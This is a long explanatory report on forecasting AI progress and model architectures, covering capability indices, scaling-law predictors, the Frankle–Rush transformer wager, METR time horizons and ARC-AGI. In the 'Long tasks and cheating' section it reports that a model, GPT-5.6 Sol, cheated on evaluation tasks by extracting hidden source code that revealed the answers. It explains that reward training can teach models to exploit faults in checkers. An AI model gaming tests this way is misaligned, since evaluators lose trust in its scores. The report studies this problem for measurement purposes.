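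Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to assuming hidden abilities at all. They argue that positing a quantity called intelligence adds nothing to a direct description of how success falls as tasks get harder. A forecaster can accept this and still use the index as a summary if it predicts scores left out of the fit. The published check is weaker because it uses scores that were part of the fit. Ho and colleagues report that the formula accounts for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

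### How fast the index has grown

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 0.67. If that trend continued, they would reach about 4.4 by October 2028, a further gain of roughly three times that from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Reasoning models are a test of whether such a line still holds when the type of model changes. Ho and colleagues calculate that a forecast made in September 2024, just before the first reasoning model appeared, would have slightly underestimated the following year's results. Every model that later set a record was a reasoning model.

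The researchers looked for a bend in the trend and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. A forecast that kept the old rate from then on would have been about 0.34 units too low after a year, roughly a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The bend came five months before the first reasoning models, so those models may not fully explain it, although the date is only an estimate.

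On the current scale, Epoch AI estimates that growth was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. In a separate analysis, it estimates growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year for the leading models and 6 for models without reasoning training. A forecaster who assumed in 2024 that training methods would stay the same, and correctly predicted progress under those methods, would have expected less than half the growth that followed.

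In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. One of the first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 137, and growth of 14 points a year from there would give about 165. Astra has a looped architecture, but its score was still close to this trend. This is weaker evidence than a forecast made in 2024 would have been, because Epoch AI estimated the growth rate from models released between the two.

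### Predictions from compute, early training and expert solutions

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score that a developer can reach with good post-training from a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, covering models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to have 98 per cent of models on or below it at any level of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives a score of 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on difficult maths problems.

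Zhang and colleagues then fitted boundaries to models from one period and checked them against models from the next three months. On four benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. On maths, and to a lesser extent on following instructions, too many later models scored above the boundary. The checks covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had used, so they don't show that the boundaries extend to larger models. Accounting for compute also helped less than one might expect. It reduced the average error in the share across all six benchmarks from 3.6 points, for a flat line that ignored compute, to 2.2.

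Lourie and colleagues found that a fixed type of curve fits some tasks badly. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to make the forecasts. They trained it on 144 public training runs of transformers with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, NeuNeu uses the accuracies from the first 20 per cent of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 words of text to predict the accuracies for the rest of the run.

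Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves that convert loss into accuracy were off by an average of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true loss at each later stage. About 90 per cent of the improvement came from replacing these curves with a network that uses the accuracies so far, and the rest came from using the word probabilities. On 13 tasks left out of its training, NeuNeu also did better than logistic curves fitted to those tasks.

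The test runs included models trained on unfamiliar data, transformers with up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines attention with recurrent layers. On the unfamiliar model families, the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as on repeats of familiar runs, and NeuNeu remained the most accurate method. However, NeuNeu can't forecast a run that hasn't started, and its forecast is available only after 20% of training. It also applies only to pretraining and to tasks with a fixed set of answers.

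Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, developed a method for ranking models on hard tasks that are expensive to run. They show a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each token, giving more weight to informative places such as rare words. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps well. This produces 80 numbers for each model and task, which a simple learned formula combines to rank the models.

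The researchers used a formula to predict how 18 reasoning models from six families would rank on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming. The average correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. The researchers fitted the formula without scores from the test tasks, but they used data from some of the 18 models, so the result is weaker evidence about entirely new models.

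Loss was a better guide when Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama with Mamba, but those models were trained on the same data and had no reasoning training, whereas the 18 models differed in both.

### Confounding in data from released models

Training compute has grown while training methods have improved, so the data can't show which one produced a gain in ability. This problem is called confounding. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring how steeply ability rises with compute within a model family trained with one recipe, then attributing the remaining progress to better methods. They estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given ability about fourfold each year when they used the slope from Llama 2, and about twentyfold when they used the slope from Llama 3.1.

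This uncertainty has little effect on a forecast as long as compute and methods keep improving at their usual rates. It matters if compute growth slows. Better methods alone would then add 0.26 units a year by the Llama 2 estimate, or 0.40 by the Llama 3.1 estimate.

Released models are also a selected group, because developers tend to publish the models that turned out well and may say nothing about the designs they abandoned. An architecture that succeeded in one attempt out of five could look just as efficient as one that succeeded every time. Epoch AI tests leading models first, so its coverage of small ones is less complete. Compute figures are also scarce for recent closed models. Cai and colleagues caution that their families are a convenient grouping, not a random sample of all possible families. Their range for an untested model therefore doesn't account for every design a developer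 might try.

Later models may have trained on material that resembles the tests. Suppose two models used equal compute, but the newer one trained on thousands of exam-style questions. Its higher scores would look like greater efficiency, even if it were no better at other work. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that this can inflate the scores of later pretrained models. Epoch AI sees some signs that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

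Contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data, is a narrower problem. Ruan and colleagues do not account for it. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence of inflation. That result covers only one exam, and training on similar questions can raise a model's score even if the real ones were not in its training data.

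Models with the same pretraining compute perform differently depending on their post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were close to the boundary on a test of broad knowledge but far below it on maths and following instructions. The boundary also moved only on the latter two benchmarks. Forecasts from compute alone are therefore least reliable for the abilities that post-training changes most.

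Some compute may be missing from the records. Ruan and colleagues found that Phi, a family of models trained on synthetic text, performed unusually well for its recorded compute. They think this is probably because the figure leaves out the compute that other models used to generate the text.

### Forecasts for a new model type

The methods differ in how much a forecaster must know about the new model.

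| Method | What it needs from the new model |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in the index | Nothing |
| Compute boundary (Zhang and colleagues) | Planned pretraining compute |
| Efficiency of a family (Ruan and colleagues) | Planned compute and results from related models |
| Principal components (Ruan and colleagues) | Scores on standard benchmarks |
| NeuNeu (Hu, Pan and colleagues) | The first fifth of its training run |
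| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | A trained model that gives access to its token probabilities |

Only the top two methods in the table work before anyone has trained a model of the new type, and they assume that the new model will follow the pattern of earlier ones. The methods in the lower half extrapolate from evaluations that take little compute. They could still give useful notice of what a half-trained or newly finished model can do.

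NeuNeu's success with OLMo-Hybrid-7B is encouraging but doesn't show that it would work on a new model type. The hybrid still contains attention layers, and it is a language model from the same period as the transformers used to train NeuNeu, tested on the same kinds of tasks. Accuracy might rise along quite different curves in a system trained mainly through rewards. To test this, researchers would need to freeze the predictor now and apply it to such a system later.

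Ruan and colleagues nearly ran a test of this kind. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on the tasks once called emergent. But the researchers stopped collecting models on 1 September, so the check didn't include reasoning models such as o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September.

A new type of model that broke the pattern would show up in the data afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' method, too many models would land above the boundary. Ho and colleagues simulated ability suddenly growing twice as fast and found that they could detect the change with their index within two to three months. The same procedure gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration.

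## Forecasts checked against outcomes

Most of the statistical studies tested their methods on models that already existed. A forecast published before the outcome is a harder test, because the forecaster can't adjust the method to fit the result.

### The wager between Frankle and Rush

The best-known public prediction about model types is a bet between two researchers on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Jonathan Frankle, then a Harvard professor and a scientist at MosaicML, which helped customers train models, bet that one would. Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech professor who also worked at the AI company Hugging Face, bet against it.

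Rush explained his side in an interview with the linguist Chris Potts, *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022). He was interested in S4, a state-space model that came before Mamba. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that their core design had barely changed. Progress had come from data, pretraining and various extensions. The wager was about whether the next few years would be the same.

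Rush already expected to lose the wager. Teams that train very large models plan years ahead, so they avoid risky changes to the architecture. Hardware makers then design chips around the transformer, which makes other designs harder to explore. He said the wager was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing, and that he took his side because he wanted to believe a small laboratory could still find something radically new.

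Frankle explained his forecast on the Latent Space podcast in 2023. Recurrent networks had lasted for decades and convolutional networks were still used for images, so he thought fundamental improvements in architecture were hard to find, and he expected to win the bet. He also admitted that neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 had impressed him at first, and that he had been wrong "again and again" about what larger models could do. His forecast about architecture has held up so far, but it didn't help him foresee how capable transformers would become.

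Two websites have collected forecasts on the proposition. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the users will_aldred and elifland posed it as *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). On Manifold, people bet play money on the wager itself in the market *Is attention all you need?*

| Date of forecast | Site | Probability of "yes" | Participants |
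|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| During 2025 | Metaculus | 90% | 16 |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 19 |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |

The wager was still open in early October 2026, with less than three months to go.

Lindy's law, the rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's essay, provides a baseline that uses only the transformer's age. When Rush gave his interview, the transformer was about 5.3 years old and had to last another 4.2 years for Frankle to win, so the rule gave him a 56 per cent chance. That rose to 77 per cent in October 2024 and 88 per cent in November 2025. The Metaculus forecasters' probability was slightly lower than the rule's at first and higher later. If the answer is yes, all of these forecasts will have been on the right side of 50 per cent. One result can't show whether the forecasters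 had useful information beyond the transformer's age.

The Metaculus question *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) was about December 2025. Its forecast rose from 85 per cent in October 2024 to 94 per cent, with 66 forecasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most leading general-purpose models as transformers, which is consistent with a "yes". Older questions like this one add less evidence than they seem to, because a forecaster who is right about both 2025 and 2027 will mostly have been right about the same fact twice.

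### What counts as transformer-like

The gap between 98 per cent on Metaculus and 64 per cent on Manifold is surprising because the two propositions are nearly the same. Thin trading may explain some of it, but the wording leaves a lot of room for dispute. Rush called the bet an "off-hand wager" in the abstract of a talk, *Do we need Attention?*, at the MLSys conference.

A second Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art), had a clearer rule. It would resolve to "no" only if the best model differed from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and close calls would count as "yes". In December 2025, traders put the probability of "yes" at 97 per cent, but the market was about to close, so the clearer rule may not be the main reason for their confidence.

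Carlini defined a new architecture differently in a question about 2027 and 2030, *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*. His test was whether someone from 2017 would recognise the core idea of the best model, and he said he would count state-space and diffusion models as new architectures.

The table applies these two rules to designs that developers have already built. It also applies a strict rule that requires standard attention in every block of layers. Several entries are matters of judgement.

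| Design | Strict rule | Manifold's 2026 rule | Carlini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with mixture of experts | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer |
| Looped transformer, such as GPT-6 Astra | Transformer | Transformer | Probably a transformer |
| Hybrid of attention and Mamba layers | New | Probably a transformer | Unclear |
| Diffusion model built from attention layers | Transformer | Unclear | New |
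| Mamba | New | Unclear | New |

Rush has settled only some of these cases. According to a trader on Manifold who asked him, a mixture of experts counts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader raised Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, but the market's description has no rule for it. When Potts asked about diffusion models, Rush said he wasn't sure whether one made mostly of attention layers would count, and that he would have to discuss it with Frankle.

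Even "attention-free" is hard to pin down. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a post from the research group of Mamba's co-inventor Albert Gu, defines a state-space model with two equations:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

Here x_t is the input at position t, h_t is the hidden state and y_t is the output. A controls how much of the old state the model keeps, B controls what it adds and C controls what it reads out. Starting from an empty state and substituting the first equation into itself gives the third output:

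y_3 = C_3ᵀB_3x_3 + C_3ᵀA_3B_2x_2 + C_3ᵀA_3A_2B_1x_1

The output is a weighted sum of all the inputs so far, as it is in attention. Attention computes the weight on an earlier position by comparing a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for the earlier one, the key. In the last term, C_3 serves as the query and B_1 as the key, while the A terms let the model reduce the influence of older inputs. Standard attention also rescales its weights so that they are positive and add up to one, which a state-space model doesn't do. A judge could reasonably describe Mamba as a replacement for attention or as a form of it.

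Developers can also convert one design into another. Latent Space reported that in 2024 the team behind RWKV, a family of recurrent models, announced QRWKV6, a version of the 32-billion-parameter transformer Qwen with RWKV's linear attention layers added. Linear attention leaves out the rescaling step, so a model can compute it with a fixed-size state. Much of the knowledge in QRWKV6 comes from a transformer's training, although the model no longer works entirely like a transformer.

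One of Frankle's colleagues said on Latent Space that the result would depend on what counts as attention. Frankle replied, perhaps not entirely seriously, that even a fully connected network is a transformer with very simple attention, a definition that would make it almost impossible for him to lose.

The proposition also leaves open which models matter. According to Latent Space, RWKV's fifth version shipped to 1.5 billion Windows computers to support features that had to use little energy. A question about the most widely installed language models might have had a different answer from one about the models that lead benchmarks.

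### Other predictions of model types

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued against the common view of advanced AI as a single agent with its own long-term goals. He expected general ability to come from a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task, and from AI systems that helped researchers develop new services. A year later, GPT-3 showed that one network trained to predict text could translate, answer questions and write code. Drexler's model didn't require a separate network for every task, but readers who pictured a large collection of specialised systems were wrong about where general ability would appear.

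Other parts of Drexler's account have held up better. Companies sell language models as services for tasks such as programming and customer support, and they use them to speed up their own research. But developers now give agents longer tasks and more freedom, which moves them closer to the picture Drexler opposed. His report had no dates or numerical thresholds, so supporters and critics can both find evidence for their view.

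In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted that by 2027 a leading developer would let its models reason in "neuralese", internal vectors fed back into the model's early layers, instead of writing their thoughts as text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas an internal vector contains thousands of numbers. They thought that developers had held back because training such models was inefficient, and that the gains would eventually outweigh the inefficiency.

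The scenario dates this change to March 2027, so it is too early to grade the forecast. GPT-6 Astra's loops are a step in that direction, but Astra still writes out a chain of thought. Grading the forecast fairly would require knowing whether a model can carry a long line of reasoning from token to token without putting it into words, and outsiders may not be able to find out.

Several prominent people expect a larger change. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. His reasons were that these models lack persistent memory, real reasoning, complex planning and an understanding of the physical world. His forecast has a date, but critics and supporters could disagree about what counts as the "central part" of a system.

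Altman has said he would bet that a new architecture will improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach thinks he is probably right, because some of the transformer's weaknesses are mathematical limits that more data and computation won't remove. For example, if a standard conjecture about computation holds, the number of operations exact attention needs must grow roughly with the square of the text's length. This doesn't show that a design needing less computation can match attention's results. A model with a fixed-size summary has to discard some of a long text, which may include what the user asks about.

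According to a summary on Manifold, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs, such as continual learning or better memory. He still sees large foundation models as a key component, so his view is compatible with either a new architecture or additions to the current one. The forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* points to small recurrent models that update their weights after each input. It argues that these models have to learn how to use their memory, while transformers can rely on matching surface patterns across a large block of text.

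The main reason to expect the transformer to last is its record. TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) attributes the transformer's dominance to how smoothly it improves with more data, parameters and computation, not to elegance or efficiency. A rival would have to show similar gains at a scale few laboratories can afford. In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 15 per cent chance that transformers would lose their dominant position across deep learning before 2028, but that market had only about six traders.

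### Forecasts of capability

GPT-4 is the best-documented case of a developer predicting a leading model's results from smaller ones. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes two forecasts. For the loss, OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove, and a and b are fitted constants. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. It measured the loss on internal code that wasn't in the training data, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

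The second forecast predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a programming test, from models that used up to 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI used a law of the same form as the one Krajewski and colleagues later used at Apple, but with the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the logarithm of accuracy. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. Its logarithm is undefined for a problem that a model never solves, so the method works only on problems that every model solves at least occasionally. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, which had 23 problems, and GPT-4's result was close to the forecast. The forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

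The report also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend in earlier models' scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline. The model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, after a lucky or unlucky outcome. Earlier models did worse as they grew, because they increasingly judged the decision by its outcome. But GPT-4 answered nearly all the questions correctly.

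Unlike most forecasters, OpenAI knew the data, architecture and compute of the model it was predicting, and it had trained smaller models for that prediction. Outsiders forecasting several years ahead have done much worse.

In August 2021, participants in Steinhardt's forecasting competition predicted the best scores that models would reach by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, their central forecast was 12.7 per cent, and the result was 50.3. On MMLU they predicted 57.1 per cent, and Chinchilla reached 67.5. The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva answered each question many times and gave its most common answer. It kept PaLM's architecture, so the largest error came from changes in the training data and in how answers were elicited.

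The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included domain experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their predictions with what had happened by mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results that models achieved.

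| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the people with the best general forecasting records were further off. Faster progress in language models raised all four results, so they are weaker evidence of bias than four independent errors would be.

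*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, although most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The scenario predicted, for example, that agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025, but the best published score that summer was about 75 per cent. The project was grading its own scenario, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the error it reported counts against that scenario.

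A prediction that looks precise can also leave the grader a lot of discretion. The State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes predictions and grades them a year later, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It marked the prediction correct after Kimi K3, a Chinese model, took first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, but noted that the lead was on one task. A reader who had taken "overtakes the frontier" to mean better models overall would have marked it wrong.

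Some forecasts include an error range that researchers can check against later results. The Forecasting Research Institute continually compares language models with superforecasters, using the Brier score. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, it reported that the best model's score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year and that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017. At that rate, models would catch up in a little over a year. The institute's central estimate was November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from January 2026 to November 2027. The range is wide because slight changes in the rate can open or close a gap this small.

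### Accuracy, resolution and use to a planner

Predictions that the leading architecture would still be a transformer have been right every year, while skilled forecasters missed benchmark scores by 10 to 40 points, but the two tasks differ in difficulty. Someone who always predicts that the leading architecture won't change will be wrong only when it does. Since 2017, no change has matched the move from recurrent networks to transformers, so the record can't show whether forecasters would predict one. ArchitectureIQ doesn't test this either, because its participants were researchers choosing between small networks whose code they could read.

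Many more capability forecasts have been checked against outcomes, and the results support a few firmer conclusions. Developers who extrapolate from their own smaller models can very accurately predict a larger model's loss and its performance on tasks the smaller models partly solve. Outside experts greatly underestimated progress in 2021 and 2022, and at least one group overestimated it in 2025. A planner who relies on outside forecasts should therefore allow for large errors in both directions.

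Capability forecasts are also easier to grade than forecasts about model types. Once people agree on the test, the number of attempts and the date, the score settles whether the forecast was right, even if they disagree about what the score means. Grading a forecast about model types requires a definition of the type, and developers keep building designs that fall between the definitions. They may also keep a design secret, and then nobody can grade the forecast.

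The most serious weakness of the forecast "still a transformer" is that it would have been of little use to a planner. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the R1 model in January 2025. Raschka writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that R1 was important because it showed that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning-like behaviour, and because it performed about as well as the best proprietary models even though anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had trained R1 from the base version of its earlier V3 model, with the same architecture. An evaluation team that had forecast the architecture perfectly would still have had to allow for longer answers, use more computing power and add new checks on the chain of thought.

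One trader on Manifold sold a stake in "no" because a change in architecture now looked less likely. Researchers seemed likely to put their effort into reinforcement learning instead of searching for new architectures.

Questions about model types would be more useful if they concerned features that affect a planner's decisions. Knowing whether reinforcement learning will use more than half of a leading model's training compute by a certain date would help testers set computing budgets. Knowing whether a leading model will carry its reasoning between tokens in vectors that a monitor can't read would help them decide whether to start work on a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. Developers would need to disclose the facts to settle either question, and neither has a record of scored forecasts yet.

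## Two tests used across model generations

A test score can show whether a forecast was right only if the test still works on the next kind of model. Two tests have been used long enough to show how hard it is to design such a test. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has measured the "time horizons" of models from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra. Researchers have tried the ARC-AGI puzzles on language models, hand-written search programs and small networks that can't read English.

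### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. It has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
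2. An AI agent attempts the same task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A fitted curve gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. The people METR timed had about five years' experience on average but didn't know the code they were given, so a two-hour horizon means two hours for a capable newcomer. On repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted.

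The curve has the formula

success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The formula gives 80 per cent when (t/h)^b is one quarter, so b is ln 4 divided by ln(289/27), or about 0.58. The table shows what this curve predicts.

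| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

These are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

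Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the 80% horizon was almost 11 times shorter. Newer models might be less reliable on short tasks than their best work suggests. However, METR (2026) found that a curve with the same slope for all models predicted new results best, so much of the difference in slope between models may be noise.

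The shape of the fitted curve also means that better results can produce a lower score. When METR changed the records of Claude Opus 4.6 to show success on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

### The trend since GPT-4

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and tested some of the models again.

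| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of just under 12 hours. That figure includes a correction METR made in March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The figures in the table are from before the correction.

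The calculation uses no information about architecture or training, and METR could keep extending the line when reasoning models arrived. But growth sped up. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. At that rate, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would have grown to about 95 minutes by November 2025, less than a third of what METR measured. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days on the enlarged suite and 109 days on the original tasks, so the choice of tasks alone changes the apparent speed of progress by about a fifth.

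The doubling time is still more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue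 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

Results on everyday work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A model with a horizon of a work week should complete well over half of them. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing code that serves models to users. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap probably arises because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most real jobs depend on context that a newcomer lacks.

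### Long tasks and cheating

METR has little data at the top of its range. In the enlarged suite, 31 tasks take eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of them. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise a model's horizon by getting just a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting.

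Scoring became a bigger problem when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends on how METR treats attempts that involve cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
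| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. With a doubling time of 89 days, horizons would take about 13 months to grow that much. None of the three values is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

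METR considered none of these values robust, so it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and a forecast based on the long-term trend in capabilities. From these, it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

This problem is probably related to how developers now train models. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, so it can teach a model to look for faults in the checking program. A checking program that worked for models trained mainly to predict text may need a human reviewer for models trained on rewards.

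### ARC-AGI's puzzles and games

METR's tasks require a lot of specialist knowledge, whereas François Chollet designed ARC, now called ARC-AGI, to require as little as possible. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

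Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. For example, every closed shape might be empty in the first grid and yellow in the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. The puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, things can be counted and shapes have an inside and an outside.

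The second version kept the format but used harder rules, often several at once. The third replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with the number taken by people playing for the first time.

| Version | Published | Early score | Later scores |
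|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | GPT-3: 0% | o3 preview: 87.5% (December 2024); Gemini 3.1 Pro: 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3: about 3% | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.5% | Claude Opus 5: 30.2% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

Models took five years from publication to score above 80 per cent on the first version, and 11 months on the second. They took less than six months on the third, if the higher of Astra's two scores counts. METR's suites have become outdated just as quickly. METR replaced its original suite with an enlarged one after ten months, and a little over three months later it warned that the enlarged suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

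ARC-AGI was useful for only a short time, partly because of its design. Its steep slope on the Epoch Capabilities Index implies that models can go from failing most puzzles to solving most of them in one or two generations.

Prior knowledge has also mattered more than Chollet intended. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The foundation's review of 2025 described a Gemini model that named the correct colours in its reasoning although the prompt contained only digits. The model had apparently seen a lot of ARC material. A new type of system may not have the advantage of such exposure.

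### Small recursive networks

In 2025, the first two versions of ARC-AGI were used to test a kind of system that the benchmark's designers hadn't planned for. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues presented in a paper of the same name, has only 27 million parameters and doesn't use language. It has two recurrent modules built from attention layers, one updating slowly and the other quickly. It produces a complete answer grid, feeds its internal state back in, and improves the answer over several rounds.

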